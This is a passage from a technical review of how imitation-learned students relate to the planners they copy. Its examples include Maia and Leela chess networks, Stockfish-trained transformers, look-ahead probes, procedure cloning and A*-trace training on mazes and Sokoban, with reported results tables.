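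A student can also make mistakes because it lacks information the demonstrator had, like the student in the junction game that could not see the prize. Suppose a robot has to find chairs in an unfamiliar home, and its demonstrator knows where they are. From the same starting view, the demonstrator turns left in half the homes and right in the other half, and is correct every time. The student sees only the view, so it will be wrong about half the time whether it samples or always picks the same side, even though the record contains no mistakes. If it samples again at every step, it may start along one route and then switch. A lower temperature can't help because the right answer depends on something the student cannot see.

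*Racing the Clock* compares two demonstrators that differ in this respect. Both direct a simulated robot that must find as many objects of a given kind as it can in a limited number of steps. One is given the location of every object, while the other receives a room's contents only when the robot looks inside, so it has to estimate which rooms are promising. The researchers trained a separate student on each demonstrator, using the same homes and the same number of examples. Both students received only camera images and a countdown of the remaining steps. The table gives the percentage of objects found in homes not used in training.

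| | 150 steps | 400 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator that knows every location | 91.3 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| Its student | 28.3 | 45.0 | 65.5 |
| Demonstrator that has to search | 45.7 | 91.6 | 98.0 |
| Its student | 31.6 | 58.0 | 72.7 |

The better demonstrator produced the worse student at every budget. Missing information is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the demonstrators also differ in how they plan (one object by object, the other room by room) and in how they carry out their plans. The researchers suggest separating these factors by testing a room-by-room demonstrator that knows what every room contains.

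In a second comparison in the same paper, which changed less, the researchers retrained both students on the same images and actions but removed the countdown from every example. The demonstrators had still planned for a particular budget, so the new students had to imitate hurried and unhurried routes without being able to tell them apart. At 2,000 steps, the share of objects found fell from 72.7 to 63.5 per cent for one student and from 65.5 to 61.8 per cent for the other.

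It isn't always clear whether a student copied a mistake or added it. With 800 steps or more, over 90 per cent of the better student's forward moves retraced ground it had already covered. The researchers attribute this to its weak spatial memory and to the lack of examples showing how to recover from a wrong turn. But the demonstrator also goes back through rooms once it has nothing left to explore. The student may have copied this habit without learning to finish exploring first, which would explain why it goes back while more than a quarter of the objects are still missing.

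### Predicting a mistake without the search behind it

The chess predictors show that a student can predict a real mistake by the planner in a new position without having searched as the planner did and stopped at the same point.

The blunder network is the simplest counterexample. It outputs only the likelihood of a blunder, without choosing a move, and is right about 70 per cent of the time. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (Zhong, Huang and Greenberg, 2025) used even less information. Its models predict a move from at most the four moves before it, using statistics on which sequences occur in past games. They contain no representation of the board or the rules, so they cannot work out where a move leads. They are weak predictors, especially in the middle of a game, but a model trained on players of one level generally fitted games at that level best.

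Maia-2 is a much better predictor, and its mistakes also have a different cause from the players'. A beginner typically loses a piece by failing to consider the opponent's reply. Changing Maia-2's rating input from 2000 to 1100 can make it predict the same loss, but the network does the same amount of computation at both settings. Tang and colleagues tested how well a simple formula could recover Stockfish's evaluation of a position from the network's internal values. The formula worked better on values from before the network takes the ratings into account than on values from after. They suggest that the later layers adjust for the imperfections of human players. If so, Maia-2 predicts some blunders by starting from a fairly good assessment of the position and then making it less accurate, whereas the beginner never had a good one.

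That interpretation is tentative, because a network may not use the information that a formula can recover from it when choosing a move. *Playing Dumb* (2026) examines this question by separating the layers of Maia-2 that represent the position from the final layer that turns this representation into a move. These examples also don't rule out search inside a chess network, since the experiments on tactical puzzles described earlier found signs of look-ahead in one. A network could correctly predict a blunder by searching as shallowly as the player, by making a better assessment than the player's and then adjusting it, or without searching at all.

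## Can a student match the planner's play without running its search?

A network can predict a weak player's blunder without doing the search that produced it. Strong players' good moves are a harder test, because many come from working out a long line of play. A student that matches them in a single pass must have learned either a substitute for the search or a way to carry it out internally.

The Maia networks, which imitate Lichess players at nine rating levels without searching, do not all match the players they imitate. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) cites the ratings that three of the networks earned in public games. The weakest networks seem to outperform their players when they keep to their most probable moves, as one would expect if the players' mistakes are scattered. But networks trained on stronger players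 improve by much less than the players do. The strongest network, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, is rated hundreds of points below them except in bullet chess, where players have almost no time to calculate. (Under the usual formula, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64 per cent, and one rated 400 points above about 91 per cent.) In Go, networks that imitated top players had likewise reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

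A student that accurately copied its players' moves, mistakes included, wouldn't surpass them but would still play at their level, so shared mistakes can't explain this shortfall. The strongest Maia must be missing some of its players' good moves or adding mistakes of its own. The exception for bullet suggests, but only weakly, that it misses moves that take calculation, because a network that moves instantly has an advantage in bullet regardless of how good its moves are.

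### Search that stays close to the imitated policy

Jacob and colleagues add the missing calculation with Monte Carlo tree search, using Maia's probabilities to decide where to look. Each Maia network has two outputs: a policy τ, which gives the probability of each move, and a value, which estimates how the game will turn out. The value scores each new position that the search reaches. On the way there, the search picks in every position s the move a with the highest score:

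Q(s, a) + c τ(a | s) √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (N(s, a) + 1)

where Q is the move's average result so far, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and the sum counts all the visits to moves from s. Q favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula favours moves that a person would probably play and that the search has seldom visited. The constant c sets the balance. When the search ends, the agent plays each move with a probability equal to its share of the visits.

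Suppose Maia gives a capture a probability of 0.9 and a quiet move 0.1, but the average result so far is 0.2 for the capture and 0.5 for the quiet move. After 12 visits to the capture and 4 to the quiet move, with c = 2, the capture scores 0.75 and the quiet move 0.66, so the search visits the capture next. With c = 0.5, the scores are 0.34 and 0.54, so it visits the quiet move instead.

Jacob and colleagues cite a proof by Grill and colleagues that the resulting policy π approximately maximises

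Σ_a π(a) Q(a) − κ Σ_a τ(a) log(τ(a) / π(a))

The first sum is the expected result. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when π equals τ and grows as the two move apart, so the search pays a penalty for leaving the imitated policy. For a fixed number of search rounds, a larger c means a larger weight κ on that penalty. Setting the derivative for each move to zero gives

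π(a) = κ τ(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the example, a κ of 1 gives the quiet move a probability of 0.14, barely above Maia's 0.1, while a κ of 0.1 raises it to 0.71.

For chess, the researchers used the Maia networks for players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often each network's top choice matched the human move, first without search and then with 50 rounds of it.

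| Moves to predict | No search | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.1% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The best setting beat the network alone in every row. McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that tree search made Maia's predictions worse, but they used a standard engine's settings. The right-hand column shows that search can have this effect when it gives too little weight to the imitated policy.

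The search also made the networks much stronger. With well-chosen settings, a network using search won more than 85 per cent of games in 1,000-game matches against the same network alone, with both sides sampling at temperature 1. With some settings it won over 90 per cent and still predicted human play better than the network alone did. Part of that margin probably has little to do with deep planning, because a network sampling at temperature 1 makes many isolated mistakes that even a short search filters out.

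### What the gain implies about the clone

At the best settings, search adds 0.2 percentage points to accuracy for players rated 1100, 0.5 for those rated 1500 and 1.1 for those rated 1900. Each network also gains more when it predicts players rated above the ones it learned from, and accuracy improves further in slower games. The best value of c falls as ratings rise, so smaller differences in expected result sway the choice. Jacob and colleagues consider this consistent with stronger players planning more deeply and responding to smaller advantages. Later work with the hidden-budget model described above found a similar pattern, in which fitted search lengths rose with rating and thinking time.

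The imitated policy therefore lacks something that 50 rounds of search supply, but it may still have learned the players' objective. The search adds both look-ahead and an estimate of who will win. These would help a student that had learned only surface habits, but they would also help one that represented winning and could look only one move ahead, just as extra search helped the junction student that had both the planner's objective and its limit. Either student would gain most when predicting the players who look furthest ahead. Changing the scoring rule might show which kind of student Maia's policy is, but the policy doesn't take a scoring rule as input.

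A result from Diplomacy shows how little prediction accuracy reveals about strength. In this board game seven players move simultaneously, and the researchers used the version without negotiation. Their search there puts the two policies in the penalty the other way round. If the values Q are held fixed, the best policy is then

π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a) / κ)

which is the Boltzmann model from earlier, except that it starts from human habits instead of treating all moves alike. One version of this agent predicted human moves about as accurately as the imitated policy did, yet scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy.

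### Learning the planner's evaluations instead of its moves

A student that doesn't search can play much better than Maia if it learns from a stronger planner and is trained on that planner's rating of every legal move, rather than only the moves it chose. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from 10 million Lichess games and ran Stockfish 16 for 50 milliseconds on every legal move to estimate the chance of winning after it. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would take a single computer about 24 years. They then trained transformers, the kind of network used in language models, to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To play, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest estimate, without examining any later positions.

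The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in fast games on Lichess. The table compares it with other programs in a tournament whose ratings are on a different scale from the Lichess rating.

| Program | What it does before moving | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | Estimates each legal move | 2299 | 95.4% |
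| AlphaZero, policy only | One pass | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value only | Values the position after each legal move | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 rounds of tree search | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy only | One pass | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value only | Values the position after each legal move | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with search | 400 rounds of tree search | 2858 | 99.6% |
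| Stockfish, the teacher | Searches each legal move for 50 ms | 2711 | 99.8% |

(Like Leela, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself.)

The student did not match its teacher: with a rating gap of 412 points, Stockfish should score a little over 91 per cent against it. The network also did far worse against other programs on Lichess than against people, with a rating of 2299 against programs. Ruoss and colleagues note that this difference may partly reflect the two separate pools of players and people resigning lost games while programs play on. But chess masters who studied the games found that most losses to programs came from one tactical blunder that the opponent punished. A student that estimates the result of a search without doing one is likely to make such blunders.

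Puzzle results understate the gap between the student and the planner. *Stop Regressing* (2024) used the same set-up with a different training loss, which spreads each target over neighbouring values so that small errors are penalised less than large ones. With this loss, a transformer matched AlphaZero's 400-round search on puzzles. The network in the table also uses this loss and solves almost as many puzzles as AlphaZero with search, but it finishes 171 points behind it in the tournament.

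Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks to find out how much the evaluations matter. The first predicted the value of each move, the second predicted the value of the position, and the third was a behavioral clone that predicted Stockfish's best move. The ratings below are relative to the clone's.

| What the network predicts | Puzzles solved | Rating, same games | Rating, same number of examples |
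|---|---|---|---|
| The value of each move | 83.3% | +492 | +252 |
| The value of the position | 77.5% | +257 | +264 |
| Stockfish's best move | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Because each position has about 30 legal moves, the same games yield far more examples of move values than of best moves. When each was trained on 40 million examples, the two value predictors were about equal, but the clone remained about 250 points behind. The researchers' main explanation is that a best-move label omits how good the other moves were. They suspect that training on Stockfish's full distribution over moves would largely close the gap, but they did not test this.

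The value predictors also use more computation to choose a move, because they run the network once for every legal move, while the clone runs it only once. The position-value network uses the rules of chess to generate the next positions, which amounts to a one-ply search. In the tournament, AlphaZero gained 215 points and Leela gained 126 by choosing moves this way with their value outputs instead of their policy outputs, although the two outputs also learned from different targets. Some of the clone's deficit may therefore come from how it chooses a move instead of what it learned.

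Giving Stockfish, the teacher, more time to search made surprisingly little difference to the student. The student scored 84.0 per cent on puzzles when Stockfish had 0.05 seconds per move and 83.3 per cent when it had 0.5 seconds, with slightly higher scores at the time limits in between. At this model size, the student's limits evidently matter more than the planner's.

The students also depend on familiar positions. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the back-row pieces before the game, a small network's rating fell from 2054 to 1539. A search works from the rules, so it can still follow the consequences of each move after the shuffle, although its evaluation function may be less reliable. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) examines the same question with a searchless network trained on a later engine, Stockfish 17, to produce a move for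 any board.

Some positions can be played correctly without search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the developers of Leela's networks, gives the example of a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break down. A depth-limited search can look many moves ahead without discovering that nothing will change. Without searching, the developers' network evaluates the position as a draw and finds the only move that draws. They chose this position as an illustration, so it shows only that such recognition is possible.

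### Won games that the network fails to finish

The transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates has trouble finishing games that it has nearly won. When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues recorded all these cases as a 100 per cent chance of winning, so mate in three and mate in five received the same label. Other overwhelming advantages can fall in the same top interval. The network then rates several moves as equally good. Because it has no memory of its earlier moves, it may start one winning plan, switch to another on the next move, and end up drawing or even losing.

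The labels of 100 per cent are correct if a strong player chooses the moves that follow. Stockfish can search again next turn to find those moves, but the student has only another set of equally high estimates. If each aimless move had even a 1 per cent chance of throwing away the win, 50 of them would lose it about 40 per cent of the time.

To remedy this, the researchers brought back the planner, Stockfish. If the network rates all its top five moves above 99 per cent and Stockfish confirms this, Stockfish chooses among them. A second workaround deals with draws by repetition, which the network cannot foresee because it receives only the current position. These problems come from how the researchers encoded the training data, and Stockfish itself would not have wandered in this way.

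### Signs of look-ahead inside Leela

A network that chooses moves without an external search might still search internally, since a search could run from layer to layer. Ruoss and colleagues looked for signs of this by varying the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. Networks with two layers solved 54.7 per cent of puzzles, those with eight solved 79.5 per cent, those with sixteen solved 81.3 per cent and those with thirty-two solved 79.5 per cent. Extra layers helped up to a point, but they would help many kinds of step-by-step computation, so the improvement doesn't show that the networks search.

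Better evidence comes from the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine. Its training works as follows. The engine plays against itself, using tree search to pick each move, and the policy then learns to reproduce the search's share of visits to each move. If the search spent 70 per cent of its visits on a pawn push, 25 per cent on a check and 5 per cent on a retreat, the targets are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Training makes this loss small:

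−Σ_a [N(s, a) / Σ_b N(s, b)] log π_θ(a | s)

A second output learns to predict the final result of the game. The policy is a student of a bounded planner, and its training data include how the planner divided its search effort as well as what it played. The term "student" fits the network in the studies below especially well, because it learned from searches by an earlier network.

Its policy is strong without search, with a Lichess rating above 2600 in one test. A newer related model also plays at grandmaster level in a single forward pass, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

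*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network looks ahead. The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and discarded those that a weaker network could solve and those that Leela could not, leaving 22,500. In one of them, White gives up a knight, a pawn takes it, and a rook moves to the edge of the board and gives checkmate. The researchers count each side's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. Because the network keeps a separate set of internal values for each of the 64 squares, they could look for traces of the rook move in the values for the square where the rook would land.

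The test described earlier replaces the values on one square with those from a slightly altered position. The researchers chose alterations that change Leela's answer but hardly affect the weaker network's. In layer 10, replacing the values on the third move's landing square typically reduced the probability of the correct first move by the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's landing square and the square where the position was altered, averaged less than a third as much on the log-odds scale.

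**Blocking the flow of information.** Transformers use attention heads to copy information between positions, which here are squares. One head in layer 12 often sends information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this single connection to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. The effect was also much larger than that of removing the head's other 4,095 connections together. Other heads link squares that are a knight's, bishop's or rook's move apart. When the heads for the piece that makes the third move were blocked from carrying information away from its landing square, the effect was similarly large in 60 per cent of longer puzzles.

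**Identifying a future move.** A simple formula with trained weights identified the third move from the network's internal values with 92 per cent accuracy. The same method was 15 per cent accurate on a copy of the network with random weights, so most of the accuracy depended on what the original network had learned.

These tests show that the network represents at least one later move and uses it to choose the current one. They do not show that it compares alternative lines, which is what Jenner and colleagues mean by "search". The evidence is stronger for puzzles in which the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. These make up 83 per cent of the selected puzzles, compared with 47 per cent of the original set. The follow-up paper *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* reports that the network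 can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, but that its behaviour varies greatly with the position.

The network seems to have learned its own shorter way of taking future moves into account, which differs from the tree search used to train it. Tree search can run for hundreds of rounds on a position, keeping running averages and returning to moves it had explored little, while the network makes a single pass through 15 layers. Nobody has described the network's method in full.

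### Correct moves that disappear before the output

Look-ahead inside a network need not determine its move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek examined what Leela's policy would play if its computation stopped partway. They used the logit lens, a technique that feeds the internal values after each layer into the part of the network that normally turns the last layer into move probabilities. In many puzzles, which they call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not at the output.

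Using much the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. To exclude lucky guesses, they required the network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the earlier correct moves had been played. So the network could finish the winning line if someone else played its first move.

Of the forgotten puzzles, 87.3 per cent involve a sacrifice. Most of the correct first moves are checks or captures, but in 68.3 per cent of cases the network plays a quiet move instead. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate, and about half of those need only two moves by the player.

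Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on these puzzles and got similar results. Changing the values on the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect. Cutting the connection in layer 12 lowered the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, and in 61.6 per cent it did more damage than cutting all the head's other connections. The formula for reading off the third move was 79 per cent accurate, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. These effects are somewhat weaker than before, partly because the correct move's probability starts lower and has less room to fall.

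In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output also rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move the policy chose. This comparison requires making each move on the board and running the network again, so it doesn't prove that the policy had the same assessment available when it chose. It does show that a one-ply check of the two moves would usually correct the mistake.

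The researchers suspected a general preference for safe play. To measure it, they took scores for features such as king safety and threats from an older version of Stockfish. For a feature c, they calculated the average change that a layer's move probabilities would bring about:

Σ_m π(m) [c(s after m) − c(s)]

The early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. The last layers put more weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

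Next they tried to reverse the shift. They used positions from ordinary play to work out which change to the internal values would reduce the influence of the opponent's threats on the network's moves, and applied it near the end of the network. At the best strength, the change raised the share of puzzles solved in a general set of 10,000 from 88.6 to 92.4 per cent. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed, and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same change recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while random changes recovered far fewer.

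This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes, but the 71.7 per cent probably overstates how many it causes. Aggressive moves tend to solve puzzles, so almost any change that makes play more aggressive should help. The same change also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved, even though those had no lost solution to recover.

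These mistakes are the student's own, because the planner would have given it the right answer. The researchers ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1 per cent of the search's visits went to the correct move, and that move received the most visits in 99.4 per cent of puzzles. The puzzle positions most likely never occurred in training. A habit of playing safely, which helps in most of the positions that did occur, seems to carry over to rare ones where it does harm.

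The network can look ahead to some extent and has a useful estimate of who will win, but its final choice can follow a habit that conflicts with both. The case therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of the three kinds of copy. A student's wrong move is poor evidence that it lacks the planner's objective or can't look ahead at all.

### How far to trust the layer readings

The network normally runs every layer, and its output stage was trained only on values from the last one, so applying that stage to an earlier layer may give distorted results. Leela also rescales its internal values after every step, which complicates stopping early. Sandmann and colleagues therefore set the contributions of later layers to zero but kept most of the rescaling, which they recalculated for the shortened network.

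When the readings were used to play chess, always choosing their top move, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 1117 after layer 11, 1670 one layer before the end and 2268 for the full network. The readings are clearly more than noise, but most play badly. A weak reading can still rank the right move first for a bad reason, and the correct move could come out on top in any of more than a dozen readings. In one worked example, the early layers favour captures and a middle layer favours checks. Most solutions to forgotten puzzles are captures or checks, so a general bias towards such moves could pick out some of them without any calculation.

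Several results suggest that explanation doesn't cover the whole set. In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranks first after the last attention step, with only one step of computation left. The look-ahead tests also show that information about the third move affects the correct move's probability. But in puzzles where look-ahead is present and the layer before last has the right answer, cutting the main look-ahead connection displaces the correct move from first place only 29.9 per cent of the time. Other connections may carry the same information, or a simpler cue may be enough. The findings support the claim that Leela works out the solution and then overrides it in many of the 8,648 puzzles, but they don't establish this for every one.

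The researchers also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks, but they ran their causal tests on only one network. When they ran the full engine with tree search, it recovered the forgotten solutions given enough rounds of search. It needed more rounds with the final layer's policy than with the second-to-last layer's. On puzzles the network already solved, the engine needed fewer rounds with the final layer's policy.

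## Does training on the planner's search record teach the search?

Leela's policy learned from how a tree search divided its visits between moves, but its training data didn't show which positions the planner examined, in what order, or when it abandoned a line. A planner that is a program can record these steps in a search trace as it runs, so a student can learn from them as well as from the moves.

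### Predicting the steps before the action

Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, train a student to predict the planner's intermediate computations before it predicts the action. To each recorded pair of a state s and an action a, procedure cloning adds x = (x_0, …, x_L), a series of snapshots of the planner's memory as it works out a. The student learns the probability of the whole sequence:

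p(a, x | s) = p(x_0 | s) × Π_l p(x_l | x_0, …, x_{l−1}, s) × p(a | x, s)

The product runs from l = 1 to L and gives the probability of each later snapshot given the earlier ones. The last factor is the probability of the action given the complete series. Training minimises −log p(a, x | s), which penalises wrong steps as well as wrong actions. Without the snapshots, only −log p(a | s) remains, which is the loss for behavioral cloning. At test time the student receives only s and must generate every snapshot itself.

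In the maze experiment, the planner uses breadth-first search. Suppose the agent's cell has a dead end on its left and the goal two cells to its right. The first expansion marks both neighbouring cells as visited and records the move that reached each one. The second expansion marks the goal. The search then works backwards from the goal, marking the cell in between and finally the agent's own cell with the move "right", which is the action. Each snapshot of the search is a grid of these marks. The student needs only the latest snapshot because it contains everything the next one depends on. The student applies one convolutional network repeatedly until the agent's cell has its backtracking mark.

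This student reached the goal 100 per cent of the time in mazes with new layouts. Behavioral cloning scored close to 100 per cent on the mazes it had trained on but 0 per cent on new 32 × 32 ones. Yang and colleagues also trained a student that predicted the snapshots as a side task and chose its action separately. The side task helped in smaller mazes but not in the 32 × 32 ones, so the extra labels do not explain the first student's result, and the action has to be computed from the snapshots. A value iteration network, the kind of learned planner that Shah and colleagues used, also did poorly on new layouts.

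This is good evidence that the network copied the algorithm, though the set-up made it easy to copy. A convolutional network applies the same small calculation around every cell. One step of breadth-first search does the same, marking each free cell as visited if a neighbour already is.

The other experiments recorded much less of the planner's work. In one, two simulated robot arms sweep particles into bowls, and the student first predicts the point the arms should move to next. It got an average of 83.9 per cent of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2 per cent for the best earlier method. That prediction is a useful intermediate step but involves no search. In a set of five small video games, the planner was a Monte Carlo tree search, and the record contained only the best sequence of moves in its final tree, listed backwards from an image of the final position. Yang and colleagues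 then made the games harder or the controls unreliable. The original search did poorly under unreliable controls without extensive tuning. Procedure cloning scored higher than the other imitators in every game. The student cannot have learned the tree search from this record, because the record left out every branch the search rejected.

### Learning A* and then shortening it

Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A\**, trained transformers on records of complete searches, including the routes that led nowhere. The searches used A\*, which ranks states by the cost so far plus the estimated cost to reach the goal. Each line of a record either adds a cell to the list of cells to explore ("create") or marks it as explored ("close"), and gives the cell's coordinates and both costs.

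The smallest example is a 3 × 3 maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0), three steps away. The trace opens with "create 0 2 c0 c3", meaning that the start has cost 0 so far and an estimated 3 to go. The search closes the start, creates and closes (0, 1), and then creates (0, 0) and (1, 1), both with cost 2 and an estimated 1 to go. It closes (0, 0) and creates the goal, with cost 3 and 0 to go, while (1, 1) stays on the waiting list. After the trace, the student prints the plan, the list of cells on the route.

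Students trained on traces needed fewer mazes. One found optimal plans more often than a larger student trained on only the solutions to ten times as many mazes. Traces made each example 10 to 100 times longer, however, so the students did not necessarily need less text. When A* broke ties in a fixed way, so that each maze had exactly one correct trace, students reproduced the entire trace and plan exactly in more than 90 per cent of test mazes.

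The researchers then used Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares, to teach a student to search less than A* does:

1. Train a student on traces from a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so that it can produce different traces for the same puzzle.
2. Sample 32 traces for each training puzzle and find the shortest.
3. If that trace ends in an optimal plan and is shorter than the original, put it in the original's place.
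4. Train the student further on the new set, and repeat.

After three rounds, the student, now called Searchformer, produced traces 26.8 per cent shorter than A*'s on the test puzzles it solved optimally. The share it solved optimally rose from 90.8 to 93.7 per cent. A student trained only on solutions, with about 17 times as many parameters, reached 92.2 per cent, but 200 test puzzles are too few to tell which of the two is better.

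A student that only imitated A* would produce traces about as long as A*'s, as this one did before the extra training. To find optimal plans to new puzzles with less search, it must have learned something about which branches to skip. In effect, it acquired a better heuristic than the distance estimate in its training traces. But the preference for short searches and optimal plans came from the researchers' filter, so the result doesn't show that the student worked out the planner's objective and found a better way to pursue it. A shorter trace also doesn't mean less computation than A*, since the student runs a 45-million-parameter network for every token.

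### Traces that include failure

A* is an efficient search, and its traces always end in success. *Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used weaker planners on Countdown, a game in which the player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives a short example of making 10 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once. The trace includes the failed attempts as well as the solution. The search first multiplies 2 by 5, which leaves 10 and 3. Adding them gives 13 and subtracting gives 7, so it backtracks. It then tries 2 × 3, which leads to 11 or 1, and backtracks again. Finally, it adds 2 and 3 to get 5, and 5 + 5 makes 10.

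Gandhi and colleagues generated 500,000 search traces with 12 strategies, of which only 57 per cent reached the target. A transformer trained on these traces solved 51.27 per cent of new problems. Another, trained on a correct solution to every problem but with no record of the search, solved 25.73 per cent. The transformer trained on traces was slightly less accurate than the average of the strategies it learned from, but a program did the arithmetic for those strategies, while the transformer did its own and made about two errors per trace.

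No single strategy describes how this student searched. The overlap between the states it visited and those visited by each strategy ranged from 0.27 to 0.57, where 1 means identical. Further training that rewarded correct solutions raised its accuracy by 5 or 6 percentage points. The improved students also solved about 36 per cent of a set of training problems that the original searches had failed to solve, though another of the 12 strategies might have solved many of those. They solved about 4 per cent of the problems that none of the strategies could solve.

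### Correct plans after invalid traces

A student that has learned A* should print steps that obey the rules of A*, and it should solve any maze that A* can. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues tested both predictions in *Beyond Semantics* (2025, revised 2026). They trained transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells and wrote a program to replay the students' traces, the search steps that they print. A trace is valid only if every line is a legal step, the search reaches the goal, and the plan matches the route that the search found.

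One student learned from mazes built by Wilson's algorithm, which contain no loops. It gave a correct plan for 79.9 per cent of new Wilson mazes, and 97.7 per cent of those plans followed a valid trace. Another learned from mazes with randomly placed walls, like those in the Searchformer study. It solved 56.2 per cent of new mazes of that kind, and 81.1 per cent of its correct plans followed a valid trace, so about a fifth followed an invalid one. Valmeekam and colleagues also found correct plans after invalid traces in a significant number of answers from maze models that Lehnert and colleagues had released.

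Invalid traces became more common when the search had to be longer. A third student trained on Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens:

| Length of the A* trace | Correct plans | Valid traces among them |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000 to 3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
| 3,500 to 4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000 to 4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

Validity is a strict standard, because one illegal line fails the whole trace. A trace of 3,750 tokens has about 750 lines. If errors occurred independently, an error in about one of every 1,550 lines would reduce the share of valid traces to 61.7 per cent. A student that almost always follows A* but occasionally miscopies a number could produce these figures.

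The fall in correct plans is harder to reconcile with the student having learned A*, which works on any maze, however long the search. The student trained on Wilson mazes solved none of the random-wall mazes. In a related test, it solved only 5 of 100 grids with the start and goal in open space, which are trivial for A*. It does seem to have learned a good deal about how A* searches Wilson mazes, though. On new Wilson mazes, the rank correlation between the lengths of its traces and A*'s was 0.98, compared with 0.02 on random-wall mazes.

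### Training on traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training problems. Each example still had the right maze and the right plan, but the trace between them came from a search of another maze with a different start and goal. If the student benefits from learning the search, shuffling should remove the benefit.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces written out as sentences. The table shows the percentage of correct plans for each student. Depth-first and Kruskal mazes, like Wilson mazes, have no loops, while cave mazes have open chambers.

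| Student and training mazes | Trace in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, Wilson | none | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| | correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| From scratch, random walls | correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| | swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
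| Qwen3-8B, Wilson | none | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| | correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| | swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

For students trained from scratch on Wilson mazes, swapped traces worked about as well as correct ones and far better than none. For students trained on random-wall mazes, swapped traces worked better than correct ones on every type of test maze. This advantage persisted in repeat runs with different initial weights and in others with a different shuffle of the traces. None of the traces produced by students trained on swapped traces was valid for the maze being solved.

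Part of the swapped students' advantage may come from producing fewer malformed traces. Across the five types of maze, 36 per cent of the correct-trace Wilson student's traces and 31 per cent of the random-wall student's contained a malformed line. For the swapped students, the figures were 10 and 4 per cent. A student that tries to search an unfamiliar maze can make a mistake before it reaches the plan, but one that has learned to print a trace of some other maze can do so whatever maze it receives.

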